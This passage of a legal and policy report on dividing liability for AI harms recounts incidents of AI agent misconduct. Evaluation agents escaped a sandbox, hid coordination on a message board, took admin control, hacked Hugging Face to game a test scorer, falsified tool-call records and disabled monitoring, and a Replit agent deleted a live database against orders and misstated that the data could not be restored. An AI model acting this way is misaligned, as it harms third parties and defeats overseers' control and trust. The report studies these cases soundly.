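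- It gave the agents their tools and shared credentials. It also let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow.
- It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations.
- It could stop the evaluations, and did so after an alert on 19 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

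OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have and use an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and made repairs. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

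According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An accountability horizon can therefore exist inside one company if the team that sees a warning cannot stop the system. A court would have to decide whether to treat one team's knowledge as the company's.

### What the missing safeguards would have changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate of compromise can drop more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt from its products. The post and one passage of the technical report name the ChatGPT harness, but another passage of the report names Codex. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so their separate effects are unknown,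 and "can drop" may describe the best case. The result is still strong evidence that the setting OpenAI chose made the same weights much more dangerous.

Monitoring is a better candidate for the careful alternative than the products' full safeguards. Filters that refuse hacking tasks would defeat a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI could have monitored the agents without preventing them from attempting the exercises. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the version it had in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

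Several other parties contributed to the incident but had less control over it. JFrog made the service with the unknown flaws, but OpenAI ran its own copy. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of their tasks were impossible, and these tasks seem to have encouraged cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hugging Face says ExploitGym's creators did not help run OpenAI's evaluation.

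Hugging Face's systems had flaws too, and fixing them earlier might have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face could also stop the agents inside its network, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it did so days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. Under the but-for test, the flaws in JFrog's and Hugging Face's software might count as causes. But only OpenAI could have retrained the models, read their reasoning or ended the evaluation.

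### How Hugging Face identified the source

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model that had attacked it. In its disclosure of 16 July, it said the model might have been a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted one with public weights. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

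The two companies made the connection by matching their records. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. That name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but OpenAI's cooperation made the identification much quicker.

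*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published later. Hugging Face's investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside system that the agents had used as a base. They used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions and matched many of them to Hugging Face's own records. They concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

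Outside investigators with access to the agents' reasoning reached a different conclusion about the motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Both accounts fit the break-in. Hugging Face's logs were good evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI held the evidence of why they did it.

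### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI let them use its models for free in the analysis. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with the original reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and estimated from it that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

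Agents had also falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, so those transcripts showed commands or results that differed from what had actually happened. All the cases the investigators found were obvious small tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because three people could not read that much text in the time available. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

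For liability, the biggest limit is the scope of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, and the quality of the company's own investigation. They could not query the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and did remove some context about how it had trained and used that model. They could therefore check a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI had been careful.

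The agents' instructions are only partly public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt but don't reproduce it. By their account, each agent was told to use one intended flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. This is relevant to fault because it suggests that OpenAI did not ask for what happened. But outsiders would need the exact wording to test whether a clearer prompt would have kept the agents within bounds.

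### California's lawsuit and the conflicting figures

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes and broke its internal policies. OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Bonta and OpenAI disagree mostly about whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the company took enough care, since OpenAI's own account establishes that it had the main controls.

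Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This claim has some support. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. These practices may still be careless even if they are common. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

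Press reports and official documents give very different figures for the incident, partly because they count different things. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* distinguishes the length of the whole campaign from the shorter time spent inside Hugging Face, which resolves the main disagreement about how long the incident lasted. KQED's early report that the attack took "a matter of hours" understated both durations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's figures for other incidents.

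| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4½ days | Whole campaign, 9–13 July | Hugging Face's later timeline |
| About 2½ days | Attack on Hugging Face itself | California Attorney General |
| About 17,600 | Recovered actions by the agents | Hugging Face's later timeline |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the message board, 8–13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
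| More than 80 | Times OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing, according to the complaint | California Attorney General |
| 27 | Such incidents OpenAI had made public, according to the complaint | Xinhua |

If the last two figures use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. Outsiders cannot check this without the list of incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on these allegations.

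California and OpenAI also differ on how the company found out. California says in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says its own security tool alerted it on 19 July to activity inside its network that came after the attack on Hugging Face, and that the link between the two emerged in its exchange with Hugging Face on 20 July. On either account, OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

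Much of the public evidence exists because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and OpenAI then chose to publish its findings. KQED explains that California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers report these incidents to a state office, not to the public.

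In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its private records, including material on the unreleased model, earlier intrusions, oversight of evaluations and any concerns about safeguards. Such records could show what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which the agents' transcripts cannot. The letter's allegations came from press reports and company statements, so they add no independent evidence. For example, the letter repeats an explanation that Wijk and colleagues later questioned, that the agents wanted an answer key.

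### Grok and the layer to blame

xAI also held nearly every control over its chatbot Grok in 2025. It trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the account that answered users on X, a social network in the same corporate group. On 14 May 2025, the account began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them more strictly and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

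xAI did not name the person or release its record of the edit. Outsiders could see that the behaviour had started suddenly and concerned one subject, which fits an edited prompt better than a gradual change in the weights. But they could not check whether the change really was unauthorised, because xAI held the version history.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI said the underlying model was not involved and blamed an update to separate code. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok too ready to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. But xAI also listed the instructions it held responsible, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The fault was therefore at least partly in xAI's instructions to the model, even if a code update had added them.

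Outsiders could check a little more in July, because xAI had begun publishing its prompts after the May incident. The public version history showed that xAI had recently added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed it on 8 July. But nobody outside the company could confirm that the live account used exactly the published text.

The claim that the model was not involved is harder to accept, because another model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions. In that case, Grok's weights contributed too. xAI could have tested this by swapping only the model, but it published no such result. It also had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame the model, since it launched Grok 4 the day after the posts.

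It would matter little to someone harmed by the posts whether the prompt, code or weights caused them, because xAI controlled all three. The cause would matter much more if a separate business had licensed Grok and written its own prompt. xAI's explanation would then shift most of the blame to that business, which would need xAI's records or an experiment to dispute it.

### Replit and the permission to delete

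Replit, a deployer that sells an online service for building and running software, built its programming agent on other companies' models and gave it tools that could delete a live database. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

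Lemkin gave his rule only in a conversation, and nothing outside the model stopped the agent from altering the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separate databases would probably have prevented this deletion whichever model Replit used. A model that reliably obeyed Lemkin would also have prevented it, so the model's developer had some control over the risk too, though it could not decide what Replit allowed its agent to delete.

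Most of the public evidence came from Lemkin, who posted parts of his exchange with the agent, and Masad confirmed the deletion. Outsiders did not have the system prompt or the full record of tool calls, so they could not check what the agent had read just before it acted. The agent's own explanations were a poor substitute for those records, since it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data and he then restored it. The evidence about permissions is firmer, because the agent must have had permission to change the database in order to delete it.

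Replit's repairs could also be evidence in a lawsuit. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent, but a court may admit it to prove control or the feasibility of a precaution if the defendant disputes either. If Replit argued that only the model's developer could have prevented the deletion, a claimant could answer that Replit had since separated the databases itself.

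## How people and juries divide blame

If the people who lost data in the Replit incident had sued both Replit and the developer of its model, a jury might have had to assign each company a percentage of the blame. American jurors get no formula for doing this. To study how people make this judgment, researchers have described accidents to participants and asked who was to blame. Many of these experiments concern cars, where people and software have shared control for years.

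### Drivers and automated cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a primary driver and a secondary driver whose job was to correct the primary driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. A pedestrian died in every scenario, and participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100.

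When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received about 64 points more than the other in the first study, and it hardly mattered which of them was the machine. When both made a mistake, because the first failed to swerve and the second failed to step in, participants blamed the person more:

| Study | Participants in the comparison | Extra blame on the human driver (points) |
|---|---|---|
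| 1. Short written scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Repeat of the shared-control cases | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Dilemmas in which someone dies either way | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The first three studies combine blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries would probably be too lenient with carmakers when driver and car both fail. The direction of the result is consistent, but the gap almost disappears in the largest and most representative sample, so the result only weakly supports a prediction about juries.

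Whether a driver had the main job of driving or the last chance to intervene made little consistent difference to blame. People with no control also received some blame. In the preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the occupant of a fully automated car that failed to swerve received an average of 33 points of blame.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested the link between blame and control more directly. They gave each of 250 people one of five versions of a crash scenario. In every version, a partially automated car had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, had chosen to use the entertainment screen, or had begun to daydream.

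Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash. They still blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, and they did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. That makes sense for a driver who chose to read the news, since the choice was careless. It is harder to defend for a driver who daydreamed, because long periods of supervising a machine tend to cause daydreaming, but participants blamed the daydreamers about as much. Beckers and colleagues had not told participants about this effect, though an expert witness probably would tell a jury.

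*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. Such cases can show that blame sometimes falls on the nearest person, but they can't show how often.

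### Measuring the human contribution

To say that someone received too much blame, a researcher needs a separate estimate of what that person contributed. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is. For a person who makes decisions with advice from a system, the simplest version is

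human share = entropy of the decision once the advice is known ÷ entropy of the decision

Suppose software labels half of a pharmacy's orders safe and half unsafe, and a pharmacist makes the final decision on each. If she always follows the label, anyone who knows the label can predict her decision, and her share is zero. If she departs from the label for 1% of the orders in each group, her share is about 8%, and at 10% it is about 47%. A pharmacist who makes every final decision may therefore contribute very little to the outcome. The measure does not reflect how good her decisions are, so her share would be 100% if she decided by tossing a coin.

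*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into categories with help from systems of varying accuracy, then rated their own responsibility. The predictions correlated strongly with both what participants contributed and how they rated their responsibility. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model.

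Participants' ratings therefore matched their real contribution much more closely here than in the crash studies. One likely reason is that they had used the system many times and could see how much it helped, while readers of a crash story knew only that a driver had a duty to watch the road. Another possible reason is that nobody died in the sorting task.

The model was designed to predict average contributions, but a court has to judge a past event. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer added three measures for past events. The first gives a person's average contribution over many past uses of a system, and the other two apply to a single use. All of this work compares a person with a system, so it provides no way to divide the system's part among the companies that built it.

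### Users, developers and deployers of language models

Experiments on language models and agents have begun to measure blame separately for some of these companies. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American participants. In the basic scenario, a user tells an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, a later group gave the user 87 and the AI 47. People therefore put more blame on whoever chose the harmful means, which is at least roughly a judgment about control.

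The fourth study, with 159 participants in the analysis, added the developer. In one version the developer skipped its safety tests, and participants rated its causal role at about 82. In the other it ran the tests, learned that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and participants rated its causal role at about 78. The difference was not statistically significant. A court might treat the two developers very differently, since only one knew of the danger.

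These results count against a simple version of the moral crumple zone, because the developer received a high rating despite being far from the harm. The user, the nearest human, received lower ratings than in an earlier study that did not mention the developer.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had asked only for money an average causal rating of 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, even though the user did the same thing in both cases. Splitting a party can also change Shapley shares, but these ratings, unlike shares, did not have to add up to a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for separate studies, so some of the difference may come from the participants.

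Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, came closer to what a jury does. They taught 199 Americans a simplified legal test of fault and asked each to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system in two hypothetical accidents. In one, an AI system deletes a business's data. About 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one accident.

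The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three participants had each begun with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One gave all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third changed them to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, which lowered the deployer's share.

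In 71 of the 97 divisions (73%) that had assigned blame to the AI, the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share, and some went to the victim or the user. That count includes people who only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 divisions (27%), the victim or user received more blame than scaling would explain. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, although even proportional scaling costs the victim money if the deployer ought to answer for its system.

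Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to prevent it, which makes the study one of the more direct tests of whether fault follows control. When a participant's answers ranked one party above another, the participant gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% with randomly shuffled shares. When the answers were the same for two parties, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% by chance. People's views about duty and ability thus predicted the order of the parties fairly well but predicted the percentages poorly.

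Participants rarely adjusted their percentages to change who would pay. In the last stage, some learned a rule under which crossing a threshold greatly changes who pays, such as one that makes a deployer with at least 51% of the fault liable for all the damages. A calculator showed the resulting payments. Only 10 of these participants' 258 divisions of fault crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and justified this by assuming a promise about data safety that the scenario never mentioned.

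None of these experiments includes a fine-tuner, and none separates the developer from the deployer. Carro and Lagnado include a developer but no deployer. Nguyen and colleagues treat the two as one company because, they argue, the two can settle their shares by contract. That may be true of Microsoft and OpenAI, their example, but it is less convincing for a pharmacy that downloads a model on standard terms. Nor does a contract between the companies bind the patient. Two other recent surveys also combine the roles. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people to rank the user, the AI and its "developer or deployer". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), on manipulative chatbot behaviour, used a single category for answers blaming the organisation that created or deployed the model. In one of its scenarios, about opaque reasoning, 13 participants blamed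 the model itself, 11 the company and 2 the user.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Real verdicts that divide fault between the maker and the user of an automated system are rare. A federal jury in Miami returned one in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

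Both sides had evidence about control. Tesla argued that McGee overrode Autopilot's control of the speed by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot in a way that encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

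Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's share was 33%, which implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million, or roughly $1.3 million per percentage point of fault. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

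The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. This brought Tesla's share of the total award to about 74%, though it had only a third of the fault. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the judge told jurors to set punitive damages high enough to punish, and to consider what Tesla knew of the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. Tesla's share of the award therefore doesn't measure its control over the crash, which didn't depend on its wealth.

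Tesla had said that it did not have detailed data from the car's computer about the moments around the crash. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car, and Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held a copy. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, while Tesla said it had made a mistake. The jury did not have to explain its percentages, so they don't show whether this dispute affected them. But if the expert had not recovered the data, the jury might have had to judge Tesla's system without some of the best evidence of what the system had detected.

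Tesla soon asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to Elon Musk, its chief executive, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). The electric-car site Electrek (2026) describes these as references to Musk's own public claims about Autopilot. Such claims can be relevant to control, because a maker that persuades drivers to trust a system too much makes their supervision less reliable. Judge Beth Bloom refused the request in February 2026, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

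Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that they asked the appeal court either to overturn the judgment or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla's 33% share of the blame could therefore affect the punitive damages as well. If the limit is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. If it is based on the full loss of about $129 million, the limit would be about $387 million and would not reduce them.

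### Cases with three or more firms

*Benavides* fits the finding that people blame drivers more than automated cars, but not the prediction that juries would treat carmakers leniently. It shows that a jury can hold a maker liable even when the user was mostly at fault. The share of fault that makers typically bear is harder to determine, partly because most disputes never produce a percentage. This case would not have produced one either if Tesla had accepted a $60 million settlement offer, which Autoblog reports it turned down before the trial.

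A division of blame between one driver and one company may also not apply to a case with several companies. In the pharmacy example, all three defendants are businesses, so jurors cannot choose between a careless individual and a corporation. They might put more blame on the pharmacy because it was closest to the patient, or on the developer because it understood the model best. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that merely describing the fine-tuner as a separate company could lower the shares of the other two.

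The experiments also leave out most of what jurors do. Participants are told as fact that a developer skipped its tests or that a deployer could have prevented the harm. Jurors in the pharmacy case would first have to hear conflicting expert testimony and decide whether the fine-tuning made the model less cautious. If they assigned the fine-tuner a low percentage, they might have thought it had little control, or they might only have doubted the evidence against it. Jurors also reach a verdict together, after about seven hours of discussion in *Benavides*, while participants answered alone.

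A better experiment would give groups of mock jurors the pharmacy case with all three companies and change one fact at a time. For example, the developer could shut off the model remotely in one version but not in another, because it had published the weights. If the developer's share of the blame stayed the same, that would be good evidence that jurors were not basing blame on control.

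## Proposals for apportioning fault

Several scholars and legislators have proposed rules that would help judges and jurors divide fault, or would make the exact percentages of fault matter less. Some determine who pays after a harm. Others determine who must test or document a system beforehand, which affects payment only indirectly, because a company that skipped a required test will struggle to show that it took care.

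### Grading each party's intent

Hilbert argues that an AI system's output combines the intentions of everyone who shaped it, and sorts their decisions into five layers:

- Layer 0 is the objective function, the goal that training rewards.
- Layer 1 is training and alignment, including the choice of data.
- Layer 2 is deployment: the system prompt, the safeguards and the choice of audience.
- Layer 3 is the user's own prompts.
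- Layer 4 is care after release, which means noticing that the system causes harm and correcting it.

A court would ask how specifically each party intended the conduct at its layer, and whether its choices contributed to a kind of harm it could foresee. The answers would determine each party's share of liability under ordinary comparative fault. If nobody could separate the contributions, the parties would be jointly and severally liable.

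Hilbert compares a model with a die. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result intends that result. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the probabilities, and is responsible for bad results to the extent that they were foreseeable. If five identical rolls in a row cause damage, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who rolls. Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01%, which is about right for five sixes (1 in 7,776), but the example allows five of any number, which has a chance of 0.08% (1 in 1,296). In court, the risk that a developer should have foreseen would also depend on how broadly the harm is defined. It looks much smaller for "overdoses of this drug" than for "unsafe medical orders", and Hilbert refers to an appropriate level of generality without defining it.

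To apply the framework, a court would need evidence of purpose and knowledge, such as design documents, test results and internal messages. In the pharmacy example, the developer and the fine-tuner both belong in layer 1, so the court would have to distinguish them by their intentions. The developer wanted a generally helpful model, while the fine-tuner deliberately trained for fewer refusals, though not for dangerous doses. The pharmacy deliberately removed a check on orders for medicines. The pharmacy would probably bear the largest share and the developer the smallest, especially as Hilbert would reduce a developer's liability when a later company removes safeguards. This ranks the three companies without giving percentages, and Hilbert accepts that there are no clear precedents yet for calculating shares.

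Hilbert says only that specific intent is "often linked" to control. The link is fairly strong for the ability to change a system, since whoever writes the system prompt usually has a more specific purpose and more influence on particular answers than whoever trained the base model. The link is weak for the abilities to see what a system does and to stop it. If the developer had served its model through an API, it could have closed the pharmacy's account, but its intent would have been just as general. A user who requests a dangerous dose has a very specific intent but no power over the checks that should catch the request. OpenAI had almost every kind of control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not intend the attack.

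On that incident, Hilbert argues that when a system does something unexpected in pursuit of an assigned goal, whoever assigned the goal bears more responsibility for having done so, and foreseeability therefore matters more than specific intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* supports this emphasis on foreseeability with established case law, under which a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Since published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer could not use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse.

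### Presumptions and common funds

Because many victims could not prove what happened inside a model, Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The patient in the pharmacy example could rely on this presumption without seeing the model's weights.

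Where several companies contributed to a harm, Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted sites. In Hilbert's summary, each polluter is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. American courts have often gone further and held one polluter liable for the entire cost unless it could show a reasonable basis for dividing it.

Common funds avoid the need to apportion fault. In the United States, a tax on every vaccine dose funds compensation for vaccine injuries, and Hilbert reports that roughly 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators pay into pooled insurance. A similar fund for AI could pay an injured patient without anyone deciding whether the weights, the fine-tuning or the lack of review was to blame.

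A flat levy, however, costs a careful fine-tuner as much as a careless one. Hilbert responds that funds should complement fault-based claims instead of replacing them. A levy on each sale also raises nothing from a developer that publishes its model's weights for free. A government could charge commercial deployers instead, but deployers such as pharmacies would then pay for risks that developers had created.

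### The fine-tuner and the harness builder

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) objects that liability rules treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the limits of a model's behaviour, its risks and the settings it suits. Zhang would base a fine-tuner's liability on its control over those changes. The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning life cycle, bear separate responsibility for its data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. Courts would judge objectively whether expanded capabilities were foreseeable, based on what a fine-tuner should have expected.

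This would count heavily against the fine-tuner in the pharmacy example. If a reasonable company would have expected fewer refusals in general to mean fewer refusals about doses, the fine-tuner could not defend itself by showing that it never thought about medicines. The patient would need evidence: the training examples, the test results from before and after training, and whatever the fine-tuner told its customers. The duty to keep records would make that evidence more likely to exist.

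The term "reconfiguration" may attribute too much to the fine-tuner, though, since fine-tuning seems mostly to adjust abilities a model already has. A lasting duty is also hard to perform after the fine-tuner has delivered the weights, because it may be no more able than the developer to alter its customers' copies. It could still warn customers about a danger it discovers later, which fits Zhang's emphasis on disclosure.

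Riegler and colleagues would make whoever builds the harness assess the extra capability it adds, because the builder produces that capability and can foresee it. The small model in their experiment depended almost entirely on its harness, so testing the model alone would have missed most of what the system could do. They add that a developer's tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, because someone with a better harness or a larger budget may get more out of it.

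Riegler and colleagues doubt the objection that the AI Act already covers harness builders as providers, a category that can include anyone who puts an AI system into service. They argue that a company may use a harness internally and never place it on a market, that the rule on substantial modification applies only where a high-risk system already exists, and that the duties of companies that integrate general-purpose models are light and mostly concern information. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, is a closer precedent. It requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they integrate, including free and open-source ones.

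The pharmacy assembled its own harness, so a duty of this kind would have required it to test the whole ordering system, and presumably to test it again after removing the pharmacist's review. But Riegler and colleagues wrote about hacking tools and intend the duty for people who report or rely on capability figures. They expressly do not propose who should pay when a harness causes harm. If a legislature extended the duty to medical orders, a court could treat a missing assessment as evidence of carelessness, but it would still need another rule to divide the loss. Harmful orders are also so rare in the example that a useful test could take tens of thousands of conversations, which few pharmacies could afford to run without help from a supplier.

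### Factors from component law

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, takes its principles from the American rules on suppliers of components and raw materials. It recommends that courts consider five factors, which point in different directions in the pharmacy example:

| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Relative expertise | The developer knows most about the model, the pharmacy about medicines |
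| Stage at which safety measures are most efficient | Fine-tuning and deployment, at the example's invented prices |
| Context of deployment | Counts against the pharmacy, which let the model order medicines |
| Whether a supplier should foresee the use and its risks | Counts against the fine-tuner if it marketed the model to healthcare businesses, and less against a developer that published a general model |
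| Participation in the harmful outcome | The pharmacy placed the order; the fine-tuner had reduced the model's caution |

Most of this evidence is ordinary business material, such as marketing, contracts and support records, so a court could apply the factors without examining the model itself. Their weakness is that there is no rule for how much each factor should count. The developer could rank first if a judge cares most about expertise, and last if the judge cares most about context. A defender could reply that courts already decide component cases by judgement, and that choosing a formula's inputs would involve the same choices. That reply is fair when the issue is whether a supplier should be liable at all, which is what component law mainly decides, but it is less helpful when a court has to divide fault by percentage among three liable companies.

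Component law also discourages some useful help from suppliers. A supplier that participates substantially in the finished product is exposed to liability, so a developer's lawyers might tell its engineers not to help a pharmacy connect the model safely.

### Duties before any harm

Governments can also try to place safety duties on the right company in advance. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways of dealing with companies that modify other companies' models:

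- **Regulate the companies that modify models.** A regulator could then act directly against whoever made a dangerous change. But there are very many of them. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would cost small firms the most, and some would not realise that they had damaged a safeguard.
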